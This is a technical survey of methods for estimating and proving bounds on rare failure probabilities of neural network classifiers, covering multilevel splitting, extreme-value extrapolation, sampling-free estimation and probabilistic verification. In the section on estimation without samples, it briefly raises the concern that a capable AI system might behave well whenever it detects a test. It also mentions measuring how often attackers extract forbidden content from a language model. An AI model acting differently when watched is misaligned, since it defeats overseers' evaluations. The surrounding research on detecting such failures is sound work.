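The estimate can also show whether training has improved the tail. Webb and colleagues tracked a digit classifier as training made it more robust to changes of up to 0.1 in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Robustness to changes of up to 0.2 improved too, but robustness to changes of up to 0.3 began to decline after about 20 passes through the training data. The verification method built into the training ran out of memory at the two larger sizes, so it could not have detected the decline.

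The algorithm can prove that a violation exists by finding one, but it cannot prove that none exists. When there is no violation, the levels keep rising indefinitely, so Webb and colleagues stop the algorithm and report zero once the running estimate falls below a cut-off. In the training experiment, the cut-off was e^−250, or about 10^−109.

The algorithm can also miss failures much more common than that, if s does not rise on the way to them. For example, the failures might occupy a small isolated region with a probability of one in a million, while elsewhere s rises towards a peak just below zero. With N = 10,000, there is only a 1% chance that any of the first inputs lands in the isolated region. If none does, the survivors will all gather around the harmless peak. More Markov chain steps will hardly help, because every path to the failures crosses inputs below the current level. Importance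 sampling missed the low-sun failures in a similar way, though the cause there was the assessor's choice of proposal rather than the score function.

### Learned scores

A classifier's margin is a natural property function, but for some failures it is hard to define a number that rises as failure gets closer. SCARCE, a method from Wang and colleagues, learns such a function from examples. An encoder network turns each input into a list of numbers so that known failures and normal inputs lie in different regions. A "ruler" then scores each new input by its closeness to the failures, for example by its distance from their centre. Multilevel splitting uses this score to set its levels.

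Wang and colleagues tested their method on random alterations of 100 handwritten digits. Plain sampling with a million alterations per digit gave an average failure probability of 0.403%. The five best rulers gave between 0.402% and 0.403%, while subset simulation, an older form of multilevel splitting, gave 0.964%. Wang and colleagues attribute the older method's error to a poorly chosen failure threshold. Webb and colleagues' property function does not require choosing a threshold, because it reaches zero exactly when the decision changes. The result is therefore not strong evidence against multilevel splitting based on the margin.

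The test also did not involve rare failures. Plain sampling can estimate a failure rate of 0.4% to within 10% of its true value with about 25,000 alterations. Wang and colleagues had chosen the five rulers from a larger set by comparing each with plain sampling on 50 other digits, which is impossible when failures are too rare to sample. The choice of ruler matters a lot. In a second test, which estimated how often attackers get a language model to produce forbidden content, one of the five was wrong by 57% on average. Another type of ruler came within 3% of the reference values, but those values were uncertain by about 28%.

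SCARCE also needs labelled failures to learn from, so it can estimate how common a known kind of failure is, but not an unknown kind.

SCARCE has a mathematical guarantee only against large overestimates. Under its assumptions, the estimate has at most a 5% chance of being 20 or more times the true probability for the levels used. The guarantee doesn't limit how far the estimate can fall below the true probability, which is the more dangerous error because it could lead someone to deploy an unsafe classifier.

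### Random noise and deliberate attacks

All the image experiments so far estimate how often random changes to an image alter the decision. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared this with robustness to adversarial perturbations, small changes that an attacker calculates to cause an error. They trained 229 networks on seven image datasets. The table shows one type of network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The noise columns count only photographs that the network classified correctly before noise was added, and the noise is uniform up to the stated size.

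| Training method | Accuracy, unaltered | Still correct with noise up to 0.03 | Still correct with noise up to 0.12 | Accuracy under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 0% |
| With random noise added | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0% |
| Against attacks | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 46.3% |

The standard network withstands nearly all small random changes but no attacks. Both can be true, for example, of a simplified classifier whose decision depends on the sum of a photograph's 3,072 pixel values, all weighted equally. Random changes mostly cancel out in the sum, but an attacker can change every pixel in the same direction. If each pixel can change by at most a fixed amount, and random changes are uniform within that limit, the attacker can shift the sum by √(3 × 3,072) = 96 standard deviations of the random shift.

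An attack on this classifier might succeed using only half of that shift. The probability that random noise does the same is below e^−384, so Webb and colleagues' algorithm, run with a cut-off of e^−250, would report a failure probability of zero. They acknowledge that their measure may be unsuitable against a capable attacker, since the distance to the nearest failure may then matter more than how common failures are.

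However, resistance to attacks can be the wrong measure if inputs are perturbed only by chance. In *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, Wang, Webb and Rainforth give the example of medical images with random noise from imperfect equipment. A network that no perturbation can fool on 80% of images may still often misread noisy versions of the other 20%. They would prefer a network that withstands 95% of random perturbations across all images, even if an attacker could fool it on many more of them.

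Zhang and colleagues found that training against attacks usually improved robustness to random noise too, but not the other way round. The table gives some support to the preference for measuring robustness to random noise directly. Counting only photographs that each network classified correctly without noise, the standard network still classifies at least 92.6% of all photographs correctly (0.949 × 97.6%) with noise up to 0.03, compared with 83.5% for the network trained against attacks. At 0.12, the standard network falls to 44.6% and the other to 79.5%. The better network therefore depends on how much noise the camera will produce.

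An assessor who wants the average failure probability over many images often does not need a rare-event method. Suppose that, of 100,000 images, 99% have a failure probability of one in a billion under random noise and 1% have a failure probability of 10%. The average is 0.1%, almost entirely because of the fragile 1%. Testing one noisy copy of each image would produce about 100 failures, enough to estimate the average to within about 10%. The individual estimates for the robust images would be useless, but those images hardly affect the average. Wang, Webb and Rainforth found that one noisy copy per image was often accurate enough in practice. Multilevel splitting is worth the extra computation when the assessor needs the failure probability of one particular input, or when even the most fragile inputs rarely fail.

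### Extrapolating from near misses

Both importance sampling and multilevel splitting have to produce failures in order to count them. Extrapolation uses only how close the test inputs came to failing. It draws on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues proposed such a method for language models in 2025. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, describe how it works:

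1. Give each of M test inputs a continuous risk score, with higher meaning closer to failure, and sort the scores.
2. Estimate that a fraction i/(M + 1) of all inputs score at least as high as the i-th highest test score.
3. Plot the logarithm of this fraction against the score for the highest ten scores, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the fraction 1/n, where n is the number of inputs expected in use. The score at that point is the forecast for the worst of them.

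A classifier's negative margin can serve as its risk score. If one test image in 100 scores above −5 and one in 1,000 scores above −4, images become ten times rarer with each extra unit of score. Extending this trend to a score of zero, where the decision changes, gives a forecast of one error in ten million images, even though no test image came near an error.

The forecast is accurate only if the tail follows the straight line. For a normal distribution, a line through the scores that one input in 100 and one in 1,000 exceed predicts that one in ten million will exceed 6.1 standard deviations, but the true figure is 5.2. For a heavy tail in which the probability of exceeding x falls as 1/x³, the same method predicts 31, but the true figure is 215. An assessor who sees only 1,000 scores may not be able to tell which kind of tail they come from.

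Schwarzer and Niekum split the forecast error into parts:

forecast − actual worst score = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term + remainder

The rank term is noise that arises because the highest test score may be rarer or more common than its rank suggests. Apart from its scale, this noise has the same distribution for every model, and it usually makes the forecast somewhat too high. The curvature term reflects how the tail bends away from a straight line, and is positive for tails lighter than exponential and negative for heavier ones. The occupancy term makes the forecast too low when inputs in use include a rare, risky kind that the test set lacks.

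They then tested the forecast on eleven language models, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, using real user prompts marked as toxic. The risk score was based on the probability that the model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a line based on 250 prompts underestimated the highest probability among 2,050 others by a factor of about 60. The second set was only eight times as large as the first, whereas an assessor might want to extrapolate from a thousand tests to a billion decisions.

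A better curve would reduce the curvature term, but no forecaster can remove the occupancy term. For example, two classifiers might behave identically except on one kind of scene, which makes up one input in 10,000. The first handles these scenes well, and the second always gets them wrong. A test of 1,000 images has a 90% chance of containing none of these scenes, although a million images in use would include about 100. When the test contains none, both classifiers produce the same scores, so any method that uses only those scores must make the same forecast for both, and that forecast will be wrong for at least one of them.

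Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its risk is easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a set of tasks into a small part and a large one, forecast the worst scores in the large part from the small part, and adjust the model to reduce the error. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, while training only to lower the risk cut it by a factor of less than 6. In a simulated maze with traps, their method cut the error by a factor of 14, but training for higher reward did about as well.

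A model can be easy to forecast and still be unsafe. In a version of the password game without safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The training also needs examples of the rare kinds of input, so it cannot help with kinds nobody has collected.

### Estimation without samples

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, argues for methods that do not need to find a failing input. The Center is mainly concerned with AI systems that might do something catastrophic on very rare inputs. Testers may not be able to search enough inputs to find such an input, and a capable system might behave well whenever it detects a test. But the network's parameters determine what it would do even on inputs that nobody tried.

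In one of the Center's examples, an output counts as catastrophic only if it is too large in 20 directions at once. If an analyst finds a feature inside the network that drives each direction, and each feature is active on 1% of inputs, the estimated probability of a catastrophe is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. No sampling method could check this figure. The estimate also assumes that the features are independent. If they were all active on the same 1% of inputs, the probability would be 1%.

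A more systematic version follows the whole distribution of inputs through the network. The analyst describes the inputs by a normal distribution, calculates the mean and covariance of the first layer's outputs, and replaces the true distribution of those outputs with a normal one with the same mean and covariance. Repeating this for each layer gives an approximate distribution of the final output, which the analyst can use to estimate the failure probability. The Center acknowledged that its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling in experiments.

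Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), at the same organisation, had clearer success in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the plain type of network in which every unit feeds into every unit of the next layer. Their method tracks cumulants, a series of numbers that describe a distribution. The first cumulants are the means and the second are the covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the values in each layer depart from normality.

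One version of the method provably reaches a given small error about n times faster than sampling on a network with n units in each layer, as n grows and the number of layers stays fixed. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but experiments on ordinary networks with 256 units per layer were consistent with the result. With the same amount of computation, the method's mean squared error was about 1,000 times lower than sampling's with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times lower with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

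Wu and colleagues' method had its greatest advantage over random sampling when estimating the probability of rare events, in this case an output unit's value exceeding 3. A comparable amount of computation allowed 5,695 random samples. With that many samples, the relative error is above 100% for any probability below about one in 5,700, which is worse than always guessing zero. Their method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities 100 times lower. Random sampling would need about six million samples to match that.

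These networks were untrained, with random parameters. Training creates structure that the calculation does not account for, and Wu and colleagues say their guarantees hold only for untrained networks. The inputs were independent normal variables, whose distribution has a known formula, unlike that of road scenes. The result shows that sampling is not always the most computationally efficient way to estimate a rare probability, but an assessor cannot yet use the method on a working classifier.

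### When the input model is wrong

A method that estimates a failure probability of one in a billion to within 9% is that precise only if inputs follow the assumed distribution. Small errors in that distribution matter most for the rarest failures. For a simple classifier whose score responds linearly to normally distributed noise, a one-in-a-billion error requires a disturbance of six standard deviations. If the real noise is 20% stronger than assumed, the same disturbance is only five standard deviations, and the failure probability is about 290 times higher.

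Zhang and colleagues found that, at a noise setting of 0.1, the standard CIFAR-10 network changed 38% of its correct decisions under uniform noise and 57% under Laplace noise, which has heavier tails. But the network trained against attacks did better than the standard one under uniform, normal and Laplace noise at every setting, so an assessor who only has to rank two networks may not need an exact input model.

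Parulekar and Liu found the same weakness in multilevel splitting on language models. Text cannot be changed in tiny steps, so they ran the algorithm on the numbers in the network's last layer, which they assumed to follow a certain heavy-tailed distribution. This avoided most of the zero estimates that importance sampling had produced, but some estimates were still far too low. They traced specific cases to a mismatch between the assumed and real tails. More Markov chain steps would not have fixed this, because the algorithm was sampling from the wrong distribution. A competing method that recombined parts of observed values tended to overestimate. It did worse than splitting when errors in both directions counted about equally, but better when underestimates counted much more, as they might in a safety assessment.

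Wang, Webb and Rainforth think that real perturbations usually cannot be modelled exactly. They advise choosing a distribution that gives some probability to every perturbation of concern, such as a heavy-tailed one if large disturbances are a worry. A search is then more likely to find the failures. But the resulting probability measures robustness to a chosen set of disturbances, and is not a forecast of how often the classifier will fail in use.

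Checking that the input model resembles real data overall is not enough either. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be arbitrarily close by standard measures, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Wasserstein distance, and still have worst cases that are arbitrarily far apart when the number of inputs is large enough. This can happen because a rare kind of input barely affects the overall distance but can determine the worst outcome.

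If the input model omits a fraction ε of real inputs, and the classifier fails on the rest with probability p, the overall failure probability can be as high as (1 − ε)p + ε. If p is one in a billion and ε is one in 100,000, this upper limit is about one in 100,000, and estimating p more precisely would not lower it. To support an overall claim near one in a billion, the assessor would have to show either that ε is about that small or that the classifier also handles the omitted inputs safely. By the rule of three, showing from observation alone that ε is that small takes about three billion real inputs, none of them of an omitted kind.

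## What can be proved about the tail?

Sampling can miss failures that occupy a small, isolated region of inputs. Probabilistic verification avoids this by dividing the whole input space into pieces and proving what the network does on each one. This gives guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the failure probability, such as 1% and 3%. The bounds hold as long as the inputs follow the assumed distribution.

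### Splitting the input space

Suppose a classifier has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which independently take any value between 0 and 1 with equal probability, and its margin is 1.5 − x₁ − x₂. It fails when the inputs add up to more than 1.5, which has a probability of 12.5%. A verifier can approach this figure without knowing it in advance:

1. Take a box of inputs and compute a lower and an upper bound on the margin over the whole box.
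2. If the lower bound is at least zero, mark the box safe. If the upper bound is at most zero, mark it unsafe. (Ties have probability zero here.)
3. Cut every undecided box into smaller ones and repeat.
4. Add up the probabilities of the unsafe boxes. This is the lower bound on the failure probability. The upper bound is one minus the total probability of the safe boxes.

Over the whole square, the margin runs from −0.5 to 1.5, so the first box is undecided. Cutting each undecided square into quarters gives:

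| Rounds of cutting | Undecided squares | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Bounds on the failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% to 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 75% | 0% | 0% to 25% |
| 2 | 2 | 81.3% | 6.3% | 6.3% to 18.8% |
| 3 | 4 | 84.4% | 9.4% | 9.4% to 15.6% |

Each further round halves the gap between the bounds and doubles the number of undecided squares, which all lie along the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. With more inputs, the boundary has more dimensions, and halving the gap multiplies the number of boxes along it by about 16 for five inputs and 256 for nine. For the 784 pixels of a small image, the method is infeasible unless bounds on the network's output can show that large boxes are entirely safe or entirely unsafe.

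Step 1 is also harder for real networks. The simplest approach is interval arithmetic, which computes a range for each number, layer by layer. A "ReLU" unit, for example, replaces negative values with zero, so if the weighted sum entering it lies between −1 and 2, its output lies between 0 and 2. But interval arithmetic ignores that units share inputs. If two identical units each have a range of 0 to 2, it gives their difference a range of −2 to 2, although the difference is always zero. CROWN, a widely used method, bounds each unit with linear functions of the network's inputs instead of fixed numbers, which preserves some of the dependence between units.

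*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) combines this kind of splitting with fast bounds from worst-case verification. The resulting verifier, PV, can also prove statements about several probabilities at once, such as that a hiring classifier accepts disadvantaged applicants at least 80% as often as advantaged ones. PV is what Boetius and colleagues call "sound", meaning that its bounds always hold. They call a verifier "probably sound" if there is a small, known chance that its bounds are wrong. The problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle, but they point out that this does not determine which instances can be solved in practice.

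### Collision-avoidance networks

The standard test is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network has six layers of 50 units. It takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and outputs scores for possible advice to the aircraft, including "clear of conflict". On one ACAS Xu robustness problem, PV took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool.

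Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, choose the cuts more carefully. They assume the inputs are normally distributed and use boxes, called "hulls", that are aligned with this distribution so that each hull's probability is easy to calculate. Their method takes the undecided hull with the highest probability, samples inputs from it, and keeps mainly those whose outputs are close to violating the property. It then fits a regression tree, which divides the hull into boxes along the apparent boundary, and CROWN checks each box. The samples only determine where to cut, so an unlucky sample can slow the method but cannot make its bounds wrong.

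The experiments covered nine ACAS Xu networks on P2, a standard property concerning the score for "clear of conflict". The table shows results for five of these networks and includes ProbStar, an earlier method, for comparison.

| Network | Failure probability, hull method | Time | Failure probability, ProbStar | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 0% to 1.5% | 47 s | 0.3% to 6.6% | 316 s |
| 2-2 | 0.8% to 7.6% | 241 s | 2.0% to 10.7% | 430 s |
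| 2-9 | 0.006% to 4.6% | 249 s | 0.03% to 12.0% | 747 s |
| 3-1 | 2.8% to 7.7% | 190 s | 3.1% to 8.6% | 274 s |
| 5-3 | 0% to 2.7% | 81 s | 0% to 4.6% | 145 s |

The hull method had the narrower range on all nine networks, though ProbStar often had the better lower bound. If both tools are correct, an assessor can combine their results and conclude that network 1-6 fails with probability between 0.3% and 1.5%.

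These bounds are certain but wide. About 300 random inputs without a failure would support an upper bound of 1% at 95% confidence, which is lower than any in the table. Narrowing the bounds takes many more boxes. The tests ignored undecided boxes with a probability below one in 100,000. On network 2-2, 6.75% of the probability was still undecided, so there must have been at least 6,750 such boxes. A proof that failures are rarer than one in a million would have to decide almost all of that 6.75%.

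Basic branch and bound, which always halves the longest side of a box, did not finish within two hours on any of the nine networks. This doesn't show that ordinary input splitting fails on ACAS Xu. PV's 21 seconds were for a different problem, and deciding whether a probability exceeds a threshold is often much easier than computing a narrow range for it. On versions of the networks with a different activation function, the basic method finished for two of the nine. Its ranges were nearly as narrow as the hull method's, but it took about 17 to 21 times as long.

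The ranges become much wider with nine inputs. Li, Chen and colleagues also tested networks with five hidden layers of 20 units that control a simulated rocket landing. In four tests, the gap between the bounds was 8 to 65 percentage points after 13 to 34 seconds, and we can learn very little about safety from a 65-point gap. ProbStar took longer, and its gaps were 36 to 83 points.

### Splitting the network's units

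For image classifiers, it is more efficient to split on the network's units than on its inputs. A ReLU unit is linear once the sign of its incoming sum is fixed. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, use this to decide whether a network satisfies a property with at least a given probability:

1. Replace each unit whose sum could have either sign with linear lower and upper bounds, and use them to bound the probability that the network satisfies the property.
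2. If these bounds do not settle the question, choose a unit and create two branches, one where its sum is negative and one where it isn't.
3. Recompute the bounds in both branches, where that unit needs no approximation, and add up the probabilities across all branches.
4. Keep splitting the branch with the widest gap until the total is clearly above or below the threshold.

Once a branch has fixed the sign of every unit, the network is linear within it and the bounds are exact. The method therefore always finishes, although the number of branches can double with every unit. Its two versions differ in how they choose the next unit. PROVEN computes bounds in a single pass, without splitting. The table shows how often each method could decide within two minutes whether the probability of satisfying the property was at least 95%.

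| Test | Inputs | PROVEN | PV (splits inputs) | BaB-prob (better version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |
| Text classifiers | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99.8% |
| Digits, 2 hidden layers of 256 units | 784 | 70% | 33% | 100% |
| Digits, 10 hidden layers of 1,024 units | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% |
| Small photographs, 4 convolutional layers | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 33% |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 3,072 | 49% | 7% | 57% |

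Splitting inputs works better than splitting units for ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs, but worse for images. On the last test, however, a single pass accounted for most of BaB-prob's success.

The image tests were also easier than they appear in the table. For the digits, 99.7% of the noise vectors had a total length below 0.02, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.0007 for each of the 784 pixels. If the pixels run from 0 to 1, that is about a sixth of the smallest brightness step in an 8-bit image. For each image, the verifier checked only whether one randomly chosen wrong class would score higher than the correct one.

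The reported decisions also fall short of full proof. The theory requires the exact probability of each branch, which is slow to calculate for noise with many dimensions, so Wang and Tsiotras estimated each one from 100,000 random samples. They report confidence above 99.99% for more than 99.5% of the decisions, which makes the implementation "probably sound" in the terms of Boetius and colleagues. An assessor could get a similar statistical guarantee by running the network directly on 100,000 noisy images. This would usually show whether the true probability is above a 95% threshold, unless it is within about a quarter of a percentage point of the threshold. The experiments show that the branches can cover large networks, but the advantage over sampling depends on calculating the branch probabilities exactly.

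### Proving a bound on CVaR

These methods bound a failure probability and need a complete input distribution. Kishida's method bounds CVaR and needs only the mean and covariance of the inputs. It finds the worst CVaR over all distributions with that mean and covariance.

It extends a method by Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*. They first find an ellipsoid that contains at least a share p of the inputs, then prove that the network's output is safe for every input in it. The output is then safe with probability at least p. For n inputs with mean μ and covariance Σ, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that the ellipsoid

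(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ≤ n/(1 − p)

is large enough, whatever the shape of the distribution. The left-hand side is the squared distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. If the inputs are normally distributed, a smaller ellipsoid is enough.

The second step requires a description of the network that a solver can handle. For a ReLU unit with incoming sum z, the output y equals max(0, z) exactly when

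y ≥ z, y ≥ 0 and y² = zy

These are linear or quadratic constraints. Fazlyab and colleagues add constraints that link pairs of units, then multiply all the constraints by adjustable weights and add them up. The result is a single quadratic expression that is never negative for values the network can produce.

Kishida describes the inputs by a quadratic loss L_in(x) whose worst-case CVaR is at most zero. The safety requirement is another quadratic loss, L_out, which depends on the input and output and is positive when the output is unsafe. The theorem requires weights for which

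L_out − L_in + R ≤ 0

where R is the weighted sum of the ReLU constraints. The inequality must hold for all possible values of the inputs and units, including combinations that the network could never produce. Because the expression is quadratic, this is a condition on one matrix, and a solver can search for suitable weights by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation.

R is at least zero for values that the network produces, so the inequality implies that L_out ≤ L_in for every input. By monotonicity, the first of the four coherence properties, a loss that never exceeds another cannot have a higher risk. The CVaR of L_out is therefore at most the CVaR of L_in under every distribution in the set, and the worst case for L_in is at most zero.

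A single ReLU unit y = max(0, x) shows how this works. Let x have mean 0 and variance 1, and set L_in = x² − k and L_out = y² − k. The constraint y² = xy allows us to choose R = 2(xy − y²), which is always zero for this unit. Then

(y² − k) − (x² − k) + 2(xy − y²) = −(x − y)²

which is never positive. The worst-case CVaR of x² is 1/α, so with k = 10 the input condition holds at α = 0.1. The theorem then guarantees that the worst tenth of values of y² average at most 10.

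The matrix step involves no probabilities. Kishida notes that it is essentially the same as in the earlier work and takes the same amount of computation to check. The argument would also work with the mean or VaR, because they are monotone too.

Input splitting can also prove bounds on CVaR, because raising losses never lowers CVaR (monotonicity). In the two-input example, let the loss be the negative of the margin. If every input in a box is assigned the highest loss possible there, the resulting CVaR is an upper bound on the true CVaR. Using the lowest possible losses gives a lower bound. After two rounds of splitting, the bounds on CVaR at α = 0.25 are −0.25 and 0.25, and the true value is about 0.03.

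### How much larger than necessary is the certificate?

Kishida works through an example with two uncorrelated inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1/4. The squared distance from the origin, ‖x‖² = x₁² + x₂², has a mean of 1/2. Its CVaR can't exceed 1/(2α), because with a larger CVaR the worst fraction α alone would contribute more than 1/2 to the mean, and the other values can't be negative. A distribution reaches this limit if it spreads probability α evenly around a circle with squared radius 1/(2α) and places the rest at the origin. At α = 0.1, the worst-case CVaR is therefore 5.

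For normally distributed inputs, ‖x‖² follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/2, and its CVaR is (1 + ln(1/α))/2. For inputs spread evenly over a disc of radius 1, the CVaR of ‖x‖² is 1 − α/2. Both input distributions have the same mean and covariance.

| α | Worst-case CVaR of ‖x‖² | Normal inputs | Inputs spread evenly over a disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 1.65 | 0.95 |
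| 0.01 | 50 | 2.80 | 0.995 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 3.95 | 0.9995 |

The certificate allows for a CVaR about three times that of normal inputs at α = 0.1, and more than 120 times at α = 0.001. The mean and covariance constrain rare events only weakly, so the guarantee is weakest for the narrow tails that matter most in a safety assessment. An assessor who knows that the inputs cannot leave the disc should add that constraint to the ambiguity set, because it limits ‖x‖² to 1 at every tail level.

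Kishida's Lemma 4.1 shows that if the input set has the shape given by Σ, the CVaR ellipsoid at level α is identical to the Chebyshev ellipsoid of Fazlyab and colleagues at p = 1 − α. For both, the limit on the squared distance is n/α, and the worst-case distribution places some inputs at one fixed distance and the rest at the centre. The smallest output ellipsoid that can be certified is also the same for both methods, but the CVaR guarantee is slightly stronger because it limits the average over the worst outputs as well as the share of outputs outside the ellipsoid.

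This is a case of a more general result. Kishida's formula for the worst-case CVaR of a quadratic loss comes from work by Zymler, Kuhn and Rustem. In *Distributionally robust joint chance constraints with second-order moment information* (2013), they also proved that the worst-case CVaR of a quadratic loss, over all distributions with a given mean and covariance, is at most zero exactly when each of these distributions gives a positive loss a probability of at most α. For a single distribution, a limit on CVaR is usually stricter than the same limit on VaR, but here the two worst-case limits are equivalent. Kishida's condition on the inputs is therefore equivalent to a limit on a probability, whatever quadratic shape it uses.

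Kishida's method can use shapes other than ellipsoids, which is the more useful change. Suppose the margin of a classifier of 784-pixel images is a linear function of the pixels, so that all failures lie beyond a flat boundary. The table shows how many standard deviations from the mean image that boundary must be for each approach to prove a failure probability of at most 5%.

| Assumption about the inputs | Flat input boundary | Ellipsoid |
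|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 1.64 | 29 |
| Any distribution with the given mean and covariance | 4.36 | 125 |

An ellipsoid that contains 95% of the inputs has to extend far in every direction, although failures lie in only one. A flat boundary reduces the required distance from 125 to 4.36 without further assumptions about the distribution. Zymler, Kuhn and Rustem's result implies that a limit on the probability of failure would give the same 4.36, so the improvement comes from the boundary's shape and not from CVaR.

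This loss of precision also appeared when Wang and Tsiotras tested the methods on small networks with two hidden layers. The semidefinite method of Fazlyab and colleagues certified none of the 49 true properties. PV and both versions of BaB-prob certified all of them.

### The classification condition

Kishida also applies the theorem to classifiers. Let f_c be the score of the correct class and f_i the score of another class i. Kishida calls a classifier "risk-aware" if the worst-case CVaR of f_c − f_i is at most zero for every such i.

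The loss should be f_i − f_c, but the condition is printed with f_c − f_i. That difference is the correct class's margin, and CVaR averages its highest values. As printed, the condition therefore requires even the largest margins to average zero or less, so a perfect classifier fails and one that is always wrong passes. The reversed sign is presumably a slip, because in the paper's results a positive difference means a correct classification.

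Correcting the sign does not fix the next step. To apply the theorem, Kishida replaces the separate conditions with a single quadratic one, based on products of two leads, (f_c − f_i)(f_c − f_j), with non-negative weights. With three classes there is only one product:

| Scores (correct class, then the other two) | Leads of the correct class | Product | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 1 and 2 | 2 | Right |
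| 1, 2, 0 | −1 and 1 | −1 | Wrong |
| 0, 1, 2 | −1 and −2 | 2 | Wrong |

The printed condition requires the product to be zero or negative, so the second case satisfies it and the first doesn't. If the sign is reversed, the first case satisfies it, but so does the third, where the correct class has the lowest score. So the quadratic condition doesn't imply correct classification with either sign. Setting all the weights to zero would satisfy it for any classifier.

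The theorem is unaffected, and an assessor can apply it correctly by using the loss f_i − f_c in a separate matrix inequality for each wrong class. Each certificate then guarantees a probability of at most α that one wrong class scores higher than the correct one. With ten digits there are nine wrong classes, so guaranteeing a total error probability of at most 20% would require an α of about 0.022 in each inequality.

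Kishida's measured margins do not depend on the certificate. Under a Student's t distribution with the mean and covariance that the certificate is supposed to cover, the measured tail margin was negative. Unless this was a sampling error, no valid proof of a positive tail margin at that level exists for this network, so the certificate couldn't have guaranteed one.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its parameters instead of one fixed set, so its output can vary even for a fixed input. In *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) bound the CVaR of such networks. They draw random inputs and parameters, compute the CVaR of the sampled losses, and calculate how far this estimate could be from the true value. The resulting bounds, which they call certified, are statistical and hold with 95% confidence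 for the sample sizes below.

Their loss for classifiers is the highest probability the network gives to a wrong class minus the probability it gives to the correct one. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive value is an error. On images of clothing rotated by up to 15 degrees, the mean loss was −0.12, but CVaR was 0.53 at α = 0.5 and 0.96 at α = 0.25, each to within 0.1. The mean does not show this bad tail, but the error rate would have, because a loss of at most 1 can average 0.96 over the worst quarter of outcomes only if nearly all of them are errors.

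Narrower tails need many more samples. For digit images, a bound to within 0.1 takes 2,520 samples at α = 1, 9,835 at α = 0.5 and 38,844 at α = 0.25. Each halving of α roughly quadruples the number, so α = 0.01 would take about 25 million. At α = 1, the sampling method produced a range of width 0.2 in about one second. BNN-DP, an earlier method that bounds the mean by dynamic programming, took 25 seconds and produced a range of width 1.57, out of a possible 2.

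### Size and assumptions

These methods have produced results only on networks that are small compared with the image classifiers in general use:

| Method | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hull method | 5 inputs and 300 units; 9 inputs and 100 units | Failure probability to within 1.5 to 7.6 points for the first, 8 to 65 for the second |
| PV | 3,072 inputs and 10,240 hidden units (photographs in ten classes); 3,072 inputs (photographs in 100 classes) | A decision at the 95% threshold in 43% of cases for the first, 7% for the second |
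| BaB-prob | The same networks as PV | A decision at the 95% threshold in 100% of cases for the first, 57% for the second, with sampled probabilities |
| Kishida's method | 64 inputs and 32 hidden units | The matrix inequality, but with the faulty classification condition |

The semidefinite method exhausted the computer's 64 gigabytes of memory on every trained digit and photograph network that Wang and Tsiotras tested. The method's matrix grows with the total number of inputs and units, and the number of weights can grow with the square of the number of units.

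If a worst-case proof shows that no input in a region violates the property, the failure probability there is zero under every distribution, so a probabilistic proof adds nothing. A probabilistic proof is useful when the region does contain violations. For ACAS Xu network 3-1, for example, the hull method proved a failure probability of at least 2.8%. It also helps when the inputs have no fixed limits, as with normally distributed noise.

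However, the proved bounds depend on the input model. In the two-input example, the proof gave a failure probability between 9.4% and 15.6%. If inputs in the upper right quarter of the square, where both values exceed 0.5, are twice as common as the model assumes, the bounds become 18.8% and 31.3%. The original proof is correct, but its result does not apply to this input distribution.

Whether a box is "safe" or "unsafe" depends only on the network, and the input model determines only the box's probability. An assessor who keeps the list of boxes can therefore recalculate the bounds for any other distribution without verifying the network again, which is a good reason to publish the boxes along with the final number. An assessor can also reuse BaB-prob's branches over the region that their linear bounds cover, but recalculating their probabilities takes more work.

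Kishida's method needs less information about the inputs, but their mean and covariance must also be estimated from data, and an error in either can invalidate the guarantee. Kishida recommends considering the amount of data and the uncertainty of both estimates when choosing α, and comparing the certificate with the CVaR measured on data not used to compute it.

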